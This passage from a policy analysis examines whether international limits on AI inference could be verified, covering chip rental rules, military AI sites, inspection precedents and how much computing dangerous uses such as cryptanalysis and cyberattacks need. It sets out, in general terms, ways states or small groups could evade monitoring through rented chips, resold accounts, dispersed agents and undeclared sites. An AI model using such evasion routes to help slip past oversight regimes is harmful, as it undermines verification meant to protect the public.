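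Location is therefore the best basis for a cap on total inference. Governments could also declare the computing capacity their companies rent abroad, without counting it against the quota, so that other parties would notice if a state moved its work offshore. A rule that forbids certain purposes needs no quota because it applies wherever the work is done, but someone still has to be able to detect violations.

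### Buying answers, renting chips and building abroad

Who could notice foreign use of a model depends on how the user gets access. The simplest way is to pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the operator's model. The weights stay under the operator's control. The operator has the customer's account and payment details, and it also has the text of every request unless it has agreed not to keep that text.

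A customer who rents chips loads a model onto a cloud company's hardware. The company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has and how busy those chips are. It doesn't necessarily know which model the customer is running or what anyone is asking it.

A company can also put its own data centre in another country. This leaves the most physical evidence, including customs records, building permits and a large electricity contract. The host government can send inspectors, but only the company knows what the chips are doing.

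Records from renting chips and building data centers are good enough for counting chips. For a rule about what inference is used for, the company that runs a model and sells its answers has by far the best evidence, but a customer can avoid that company's scrutiny by renting chips and running an open-weight model.

### What US law covers

Until November 2026, US export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their rental. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls. BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

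Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to use 15,000 B200s belonging to a Japanese cloud provider, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. None of this was secret or illegal. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could have remote access to 670,000 H100-equivalents. IAPS calculates that this would increase China's advanced computing power by about 60 percent. The increase would be closer to 25 percent if China already has the 2.8 million H100-equivalents estimated in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

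A new rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still counts. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the same test has applied to buying chips since 2023.

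The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 758 H100s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times that size. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small for training, but it is nearly 50 times the size of an exempt site under MIRI's draft treaty and could run very roughly 16,000 to 43,000 agents. The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which are networked to share work as one unit. A customer could apparently run the same number of additional agents in a second data centre that was not linked to the first in this way.

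Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption is sensible, but a cloud company can apply it only if it knows what its tenants are running, and its rental records do not include that information.

### Knowing the customer

Rules about foreign customers also depend on cloud companies identifying them. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) recounts that in October 2023 President Biden ordered reporting on foreign use of US cloud services, and that the order was repealed in January 2025. The new rule restores part of that requirement. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China,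 Russia and Iran must identify their end users.

Washington also relies on checks by Chinese companies. The January 2026 rule that allows some chip sales to China requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). US officials will find it hard to tell whether these companies are screening properly.

Congress has considered going further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Under the Senate version, the Commerce Department could require a licence when a Chinese company wants to rent advanced chips in an overseas data centre (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In November, ABC News mentioned only its passage by the House. *US Cloud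 Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse.

The Senate and House versions of the Remote Access Security Act differ in which cloud services they cover. IAPS points out that the Senate's text covers only customers who rent the bare hardware. It leaves out managed platforms, where the cloud company also supplies the software for training or running a model, and IAPS recommends adding them. The House's definition appears broad enough to cover finished software services too, including buying a model's answers through an API. A law based on the Senate's text could help monitor rented chips but would not cover API customers.

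### Eighteen days without Fable

The US government has tried once to control access to models themselves. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off access to make sure it complied. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a provider that answers a prompt from abroad has exported anything. IAPS also finds it unclear whether the order covered remote use or only sending out the model itself.

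Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*). The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter).

Anthropic's response to the order is discouraging for any treaty that counts inference by user. The company has better records of its users than any foreign inspector could get, and it still found it safer to turn everyone away. But this is only one case, and the order came without warning. It also applied by nationality, which is harder to establish than location, so it covered foreigners in the United States but not Americans abroad. With a year to prepare, a provider could probably do much better.

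It would still work poorly for requests that pass through other software. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies build models into internal tools and agents, which forward requests automatically. The provider then sees the company that built the tool but may know nothing about the person using it.

### Distillation and resold accounts

Developers have their own country restrictions. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, and in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from countries where it does not sell.

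The dispute over distillation suggests that restrictions like these let a lot of use through. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it requires a great many of them. If the accusation is correct, the companies obtained those answers despite rules meant to keep them out.

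*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

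How the answers got out matters more for verification than who is right about the effect. The government that issued the advisory has an interest in the outcome, but according to Reuters, the Chinese side defended the practice as normal rather than denying it.

A provider could not identify such a customer by volume alone. The 55 billion tokens that could train a useful small model are about 0.02 percent of what the marketplace OpenRouter handles in a week. The provider would have to recognise that many small accounts belonged to one customer. The scattered agents pose the same problem, but here the accounts are in different names.

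Resale makes it even harder to attribute inference to the right state. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). When access is resold, the provider's records show the reseller's name and country, so a treaty that counted inference by user would attribute it to the wrong state. Providers can close such accounts when they find them, which makes evasion harder. That may be enough to keep a country from running most of its economy on a forbidden model, but it is unlikely to stop a small group that needs a few hundred agents.

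### States that never join

A treaty would have the same problem with non-parties, which MIRI's draft addresses mainly by withholding chips. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any state outside the agreement. MIRI hopes that access to chips will persuade states to join. One precedent it cites is the export controls that Western countries coordinated against the Communist bloc during the Cold War.

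According to the notes to Article VI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, non-parties could still remotely use chips rented in party countries, where inspectors would check that nobody was using them for prohibited training. If this arrangement proved too lenient, the parties could ban non-parties from renting chips or from using models through APIs.

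This works for a treaty about training, but a treaty limiting inference would also have to specify whose quota a non-party's work counts against. If the treaty counted inference by user, a non-party would have no quota and could rent as much compute as it liked. If it counted by location, the host would give up part of its own quota and would presumably charge for it, which is another reason to prefer counting by location.

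The further bans have a drawback that is missing from the notes. A non-party that rents chips or buys answers leaves records with companies that inspectors can question. Cutting it off means no new records, and gives it a stronger reason to smuggle chips or make its own. A ban therefore makes the most sense against a state that has few chips and little prospect of getting more.

How much pressure the suppliers could apply depends on who they are. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and MIRI notes that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory production. If the United States, China and the countries that host these companies were all parties, a non-party would have nowhere to buy new chips in quantity. If China stayed outside, it could supply itself and others from its own industry, though not yet with as many chips as it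 wants. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages of computing power are holding Chinese AI companies back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as all of them together.

Smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips get past controls of this kind. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total and about equal to the amount it reportedly rents. The controls have evidently left China short of chips despite this smuggling. A treaty with inspectors at the factories should do better, because the present controls do not track every chip to its destination.

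Withholding new chips also leaves a state with the chips it already has. MIRI says that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a non-party's stock would dwindle, but it could do a lot of inference in the meantime. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the US government never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026, would have limited chip exports to most countries, and its limits give an idea of the scale. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculates that each of these countries could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, twice that if it adopted US-style controls, and still more by working with approved American cloud companies. At the rates estimated for exempt sites, 50,000 H100s could run between one and three million agents.

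### What a host needs

A non-party that wanted to sell inference to the rest of the world would need network connections, electricity and chips.

Serving inference across borders requires little network capacity. At the rate of DeepSeek's service in February 2025, all the text going in and out of 100,000 H100s would be about 8 gigabits a second, far less than one optical fibre can carry.

Electricity is a bigger obstacle, mainly because it takes time to obtain. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy find that computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, accounts for most of the investment in a data centre. Cheap land and labour therefore give a country little advantage. The United Arab Emirates ranks near the top of their list because projects there move quickly, but a regional war that delayed them by a year and a half would drop it to fourth place.

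South-East Asia shows how quickly a region can become a host for foreign customers' inference. Carnegie expects the region's data centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Much of the region's capacity will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, so the Nairobi tenant's provider would be one of many foreign customers.

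Neither region supplies its own advanced chips, however, which gives the United States considerable control over both. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report monthly. Stan adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. If the Malaysian government offered the country as a haven for unlimited inference, it would risk losing its suppliers and its largest investors.

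Chips can still be diverted from such places. ABC News reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore government has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. A host country that tolerated diversion could put chips in its own undeclared buildings as easily as it could let them reach someone else's.

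Suppliers also have the most control before delivery. If Malaysia stayed out of a treaty signed in 2029, the chips already there would keep working, and many of the long contracts would still be running. A seller that wants inspectors to have access to a foreign site should therefore make that access a condition of the sale, because by the time a treaty is ready, the host may already have enough chips for several years.

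## Government and military inference

A country that hosts foreign customers depends on suppliers, who can demand access for inspectors. The governments that would write an agreement are much less exposed to such pressure, and the last part of the fourth premise concerns their own secret sites. The same state would sign the agreement, write the declaration and decide where inspectors may go.

Some government inference is more secret than the rest. Suppose a US Air Force mechanic asks a model why an engine keeps overheating. If the question contains nothing secret, it can go to a commercial cloud. If it mentions a secret mission, it has to go to a classified cloud, which a company runs for government agencies on separate networks. At a remote base, the question might go to an air-gapped server, which has no connection to outside networks. The aircraft could also carry a chip that diagnoses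 the engine in flight.

| Where the model runs | What an outsider could observe | What the outsider would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | The building, its power use, chip deliveries and, with legal powers, the company's records | Anything the government forbids the company to disclose |
| Classified cloud | The building, its power use and chip deliveries | Which agency uses which chips, with what models and for what |
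| Air-gapped cluster at a base or laboratory | Chip deliveries, and the building if the cluster is large | Almost everything else, and the whole site if it is small |
| Weapon or vehicle | The vehicle itself and the maker's advertising | Whether it carries a model at all, and which one |

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The best-documented military AI service is GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for unclassified work, which opened in December 2025. It offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and a military version of ChatGPT. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that this version may handle "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive but not secret). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform by September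 2026, and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

The number of users is a poor guide to capacity. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from May 2026, reports "tens of millions of prompts" in the platform's first five months. Fifty million prompts producing 1,000 tokens each would total 50 billion tokens, which DeepSeek's service generated in about seven hours in February 2025. Agents could add far more. The release mentions hundreds of thousands of them, but not how heavily they are used. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the conference Harper covered that the department is short of computing capacity and needs models no bigger than each task requires.

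The press release is mainly about classified work. Eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term. Some already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The release gives no chip counts or contract values, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use the tools.

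Contract values would not help much in estimating how much computing power the military uses. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) describes earlier awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which the Pentagon capped at $200 million each. If a company spent all of that on H100s at $2.50 an hour each, it could rent about 9,000 of them for a year. But the money also pays for engineers and software, and the military can buy computing power under other contracts.

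The most useful official figure comes from a supplier, Amazon, which plans to invest up to $50 billion in data centres for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. They will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, the last of which handles sensitive unclassified work. If all of that powered servers with GB200 chips, it would provide about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The true number will probably be lower, because some of the capacity is for scientific supercomputing and some may use Amazon's own chips. Amazon does not divide the total by security level. Even if only a tenth of the 1.6 million were for secret work, that would be roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents, the same computing power as 10,000 of the clusters that MIRI's draft treaty exempts.

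Outsiders can therefore learn roughly how much capacity a supplier is building, but very little about how it is used. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that the news site The Intercept had to sue to get records of the military's dealings with AI companies. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) addresses what the department tells Congress and the public about how it uses these tools. A foreign inspector would start with less access to such information than a US senator has.

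### Closed weights on government machines

Some government sites run models that the public can reach only through a developer's service. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, also use Venado. It was used for open science in its first year, including materials and disease research, and then moved to a classified network. Researchers now use it to study problems such as how plutonium ages (NNSA (2025)).

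Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each comparable to an H100. Even if each chip drew 1.6 kilowatts, as an H100 does with cooling included, together they would draw only about 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect the site reliably. They could run very roughly 50,000 to 150,000 agents with a model like Kimi K2.5. This capacity is publicly known because the US government announced it, but another government could run a similar machine in secret.

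The NNSA has announced two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, built on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026). In June 2026 the agency opened a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026).

Smaller customers can buy something similar ready-made. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a fully disconnected version of Google's cloud that runs Gemini on the customer's premises, on hardware Google supplies. Google Cloud says the US government has authorised this version for Secret and Top Secret missions. Google also sells a rugged air-gapped appliance for use in the field, and TechRadar's *Google Cloud unveils its most rugged and tough deployment to date* names an Air Force office as an early customer. The appliance received authorisation for secret data in May 2025 (Palmer, 2025).

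These arrangements weaken the plan to keep the strongest weights in a few monitored data centres. If the machine really has no outside connection, the weights must be on it, and the developer can't monitor requests remotely. A verifier could ask Google where it delivered its hardware, but the customer's government might forbid Google to answer. Intelligence agencies also want wider access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models, though testing a model does not require keeping a copy.

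### What is known about China

No comparable official figures are public for China, and most of the evidence comes from research papers and purchasing notices. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military intelligence work. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, that model fits on an ordinary gaming chip. In October 2025 Reuters described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that used DeepSeek's AI, and found that a dozen tenders from the armed forces that year named DeepSeek.

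This is evidence of the Chinese military's interest in these models, but not of how many chips it uses to run them. Since both developers publish their weights, the military can run the models without a contract with either company, and the companies may have no records for a verifier to examine.

The difference in openness could make an agreement harder to negotiate. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) examines the limits of American military AI using a press release that lists the Pentagon's eight suppliers. American analysts have no similar source on China. Each government might therefore think it would give up more than it gained, Washington because it already discloses more and Beijing because inspections would be a bigger change.

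### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and an army, the system must comply with the act, but the army's use of it remains excluded. Nobody has to declare what falls under the exclusion. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

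The exclusion of military and national security uses weakens the AI Act only slightly, because the act mainly protects people in Europe from unsafe or abusive products and leaves national security to the member states. But governments would accept an inference limit partly because they feared what a rival's army or intelligence service might do with AI, so the same exclusion would exempt the work they most wanted to know about.

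### Managed access to military sites

Some arms-control agreements allow inspections of military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including a military base. The inspected state can't simply refuse, but it can insist on managed access, which lets inspectors see enough to judge compliance while the state protects its secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to detecting whether particular substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected violation.

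Challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention would work much better for counting chips than for checking what the chips are running. An inspector could count servers under a cloth, but the convention lets the host log off the machines that an inference inspector would need to examine. Delay would also do more damage than it does in chemical inspections. A host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Removing every trace of a nerve agent in that time is difficult, but an operator can delete a model and its records in minutes. The procedure has also never had a real test, since no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect.

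Nuclear inspectors have more experience with military sites. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, but it did not get in until September 2015, after Iranian staff had taken samples while the agency monitored them. The IAEA concluded that Iran's building work in the meantime had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The agency still found two particles of processed uranium, whereas a deleted computation leaves no comparable trace.

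The nuclear system also has a more useful military exemption than the EU's. Under a standard IAEA agreement, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that does not involve explosives, such as a submarine reactor. The IAEA may not demand classified information about the project, but the state must report the total quantity and composition of the material. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, has been negotiating such an arrangement. The equivalent for AI would be for a state to declare how many military chips it has, with no inspection of what they are used for.

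The United States and China have much weaker nuclear obligations, because both had nuclear weapons before the system began. They accept some inspections voluntarily, and the United States may exclude any activity of direct national security significance. Treaties between Washington and Moscow are therefore a closer precedent for an agreement between the two leading AI powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that under the 1991 START treaty, the two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. They also shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

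### The dilemma of secret sites

The argument that military secrecy defeats an inference limit has four premises:

1. Armed forces and intelligence agencies run capable models at secret sites.
2. If an agreement exempts those sites, each state can put as much inference there as it likes.
3. If an agreement covers them, inspectors have to learn something about them.
4. States will refuse to reveal what the inspectors need to learn.

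The American announcements establish the first premise for the United States, and it is a reasonable assumption for China. The second premise is true of an exemption like the EU's. Under such an exemption, a state that has promised to stay below 400,000 H100s but is running 500,000 could comply immediately by assigning 100,000 of them to its defence ministry, without moving any chips. But the submarine rule shows that an exemption can require a declared total, and negotiators could cap that total.

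The information inspectors need depends on the limit, ranging from a count of chips for a cap on total inference to evidence about the work itself for a rule on what inference may be used for.

States have revealed some of this before, so the fourth premise is too strong. Governments that exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear missiles could presumably exchange those of their data centres. They might still hesitate, because an adversary could use the coordinates to plan an attack. According to MIRI's draft treaty, one advantage of gathering chips in known places is that other states could disable them more easily.

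The premise is much more plausible for purpose rules, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the company wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. By 10 September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models. A department that rejects such terms from an American supplier is unlikely to let an international body check what it uses models for, especially one where China has a veto.

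A treaty would at least restrict the Chinese military too, which Anthropic's contract could not do. Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer as responding to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." That objection doesn't apply to a limit that binds everyone, but it would apply if the other side's military sites were exempt and large.

### Counting chips at the gate

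One response to the dilemma is to count military chips without looking at what they do. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took a somewhat similar approach. For thirteen years, inspectors could stand at the gates of designated former missile plants and weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile. They could X-ray some of these vehicles, but they could not go inside the plants.

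At a military data centre, inspectors could record the servers that arrive and leave while a meter outside the fence measured the power. If the site declared 20,000 H100s, which need about 33 megawatts with cooling, and the meter showed 50, the inspectors would know something was wrong without learning which models the site ran. The readings could reveal some secrets, since a sudden rise might mean analysts were working through the night before an operation. Monthly totals would reveal less and still be enough to verify a cap.

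Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles, because a person can carry several H100s in a rucksack. The power meter would reveal a large discrepancy but not a few dozen extra chips, which are too few to matter for a cap on a country's total. Counting chips therefore resolves the dilemma fairly well for such a cap, provided that the state declares the site.

Capping the military exemption does little for a purpose rule. If each state could keep 50,000 H100s at military sites where nobody checked the work, it could run one to three million agents there. A forbidden research project could easily stay within that limit.

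### Article VII, paragraph 5

MIRI's draft treaty (Article VII, paragraph 5) directs the agreement's technical body to vary its methods according to how likely a site's chips are to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. More sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when inspectors do enter.

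Automated monitoring is not yet good enough to replace people. According to the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, current technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring. Until something better exists, MIRI expects verification to require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off. It thinks secure on-chip mechanisms might take two to five years to develop. Paragraph 5 would thus reduce physical access at sites belonging to intelligence agencies, which are better than almost anyone at defeating monitoring equipment.

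Paragraph 3 partly makes up for this. If the technical body can't get enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, their owner has to turn them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. A state that revealed too little would therefore lose the use of its chips. The rule is sensible in principle, but a government would have to accept that an international body could shut down its intelligence agency's models, possibly during a war.

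The draft also needs less from these methods than an inference limit would, because it mainly targets large-scale training. Slow cables between the chips would hinder such training but leave most inference unaffected, so a rule based on the purpose of inference would still require evidence of what the mechanic and everyone else at the site were asking.

### Data centres and weapons in the Oxford report

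Harack and colleagues, in their report for Oxford's AI governance initiative, assume from the start that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may need to regulate even that work in detail. In their view, the central political difficulty is the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make them less secure. They still expect rules on data-centre computations to become verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

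One proposed scheme needs verification equipment in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. In the mechanic's case, the equipment could keep a sealed record of the question and the answer. The jointly verified data centre could then re-run a random sample of such records and report only whether the answers matched and the work was permitted, so no foreign inspector would read about the engine or the mission.

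This is the best available answer to the dilemma, because it would let inspectors check a purpose rule without seeing the work. But the air force would have to send secret records, and probably the model's weights, to a building that a rival had helped to check. One undiscovered flaw could expose everything sent there. A government might accept that risk for supply reports but refuse it for war plans, which would leave the most sensitive work exempt. Nobody has built such a system at scale, and it would cover only the sites that states declare.

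Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. They rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today and a "limited" extent after five years of effort. Monitoring equipment on a drone could expose the drone's position or performance to an enemy, and an inspector who checked its software could not be sure that it was still running the same software hours later.

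Chips in weapons may matter little to an inference limit. If 10,000 drones each carried a chip with a twentieth of an H100's speed, their combined speed would equal that of only 500 H100s. Each chip could run only a small model, and a fleet in the field would be poorly suited to automating AI research. A treaty could leave weapons to other agreements and still cover nearly all the inference it is meant to limit.

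A treaty exemption for mobile systems would still need to limit the computing hardware in each vehicle. A generator on a truck can power a server with eight H100s, which is enough to run a model with a trillion parameters. A hundred such trucks would carry 800 H100s. If the treaty exempted everything mobile, a state could park them behind a barracks and run them as a data centre.

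## Which dangerous uses need large amounts of inference

The fifth premise of the dispersion argument is that dangerous uses would need no more inference than a monitoring scheme misses. Dispersion would matter much less if the worst uses needed large amounts of inference in one building, because inspectors could then look for the building.

How easily a project can hide depends on how much inference it needs in total, how soon it needs the results and whether its chips have to be in one place. Suppose a project needs 40,000 H100-hours of inference. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft treaty would exempt, could finish it in 104 days. To finish in 60 hours, the project would need 667 H100s. These could be spread across 42 exempt sites if the parts of the work were independent, but they would have to be in one data centre if the chips needed fast links.

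These figures come from a real case, in which an AI model found a weakness in a method of protecting data.

### The HAWK attack in chip-hours

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. Its designers proposed it as a US standard that quantum computers could not break, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no data at risk.

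Several agents worked on the problem together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography occasionally advised them on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models.

Anthropic does not say how many chips this took, but the cost puts a limit on the number. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, then

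$100,000 ÷ $2.50 = 40,000 H100-hours

40,000 H100-hours ÷ 60 hours ≈ 667 H100s.

With cooling, 667 H100s draw about 1.1 megawatts, a ninth of what satellites reliably detect.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic's price at least covers the rent of the chips. The price probably also covers research, staff and profit. If only half of it went on chips, the project used about 330 chips. A lower rent would raise the bound; at $1.50 an hour per chip, it would be about 1,100 chips. The calculation also assumes that the agents worked steadily. If they had done all their work in the ten busiest hours, they would have needed up to 4,000 chips during those hours. The bound excludes any ordinary processors that ran the mathematical software.

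A second result in the same publication suggests that the true number could be much lower. The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. This cost about the same and took about a week. The model generated a billion tokens in that time, or about 1,650 a second, which is equivalent to 33 agents generating 50 tokens a second each. With a model like DeepSeek's and requests of ordinary length, an exempt site that generates 17,000 to 45,000 tokens a second could produce a billion in 6 to 16 hours. Mythos Preview may need much more computing power than DeepSeek's model, and research agents read long documents, so the real requirement is probably between these hours and the 104 days.

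The parts of the work could run in different places. Two agents developed the main idea of the HAWK attack by exchanging messages, after one of them had rejected it too early.

Chips were therefore a minor obstacle compared with model quality. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. However, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, so it may not have required exceptional originality. If it didn't, open-weight models, which trail closed ones by months, may soon be able to do similar work.

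Human checking was a bigger obstacle for the AES result. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the model could write a program that carried it out on a small version of the scheme.

A project of this size would also be too small to notice in a large company's computing budget. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, by You's estimate, or $100,000 about every 80 seconds.

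### Cyberattacks with cheap models

Most cyberattacks do not require new mathematics or the best models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned about attackers' use of cheap open models. It also said, as CyberScoop reported, that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

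One such attack needs little inference. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. An agent writing nonstop for 20 hours at 50 tokens a second would produce 3.6 million tokens, which an exempt site can generate in less than four minutes. GLM-5.2 fell behind the best closed models on that test because of limited ability rather than limited inference.

Finding unknown flaws in software takes a stronger model. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every program the company tested. A criminal group cannot download that model, but it could use an open-weight model of similar ability once somebody publishes one.

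More inference mainly lets an attacker reach more victims. The 340 to 900 agents that an exempt site supports could work on several hundred targets at once, and the agents at ten such sites could work on several thousand. Speed matters when a software company announces a flaw and its customers have a few days to install the patch. An attacker would then want more agents for a short time, but the agents could still run at separate sites because attacks on different companies do not depend on each other.

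Cyberattacks therefore support the fifth premise. A strict cap on a country's total inference might reduce the number of attacks, but it would not stop a small group from carrying out a serious one. Better security would help more, at least against the attacks the British agency described.

### Help with biological weapons

Inference scaling generally makes stealing a model's weights less attractive, because a company that wanted to serve millions of customers would need a lot of computing power for every answer. Ord explains that theft is still attractive to somebody who has only a few tasks and can afford to spend heavily on each, such as a group that needs good answers to a small number of questions about a biological weapon.

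Extra inference can also partly make up for a weaker model. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. Performance often reaches a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help. Still, more models could become good enough for a few dangerous tasks than their ordinary scores suggest.

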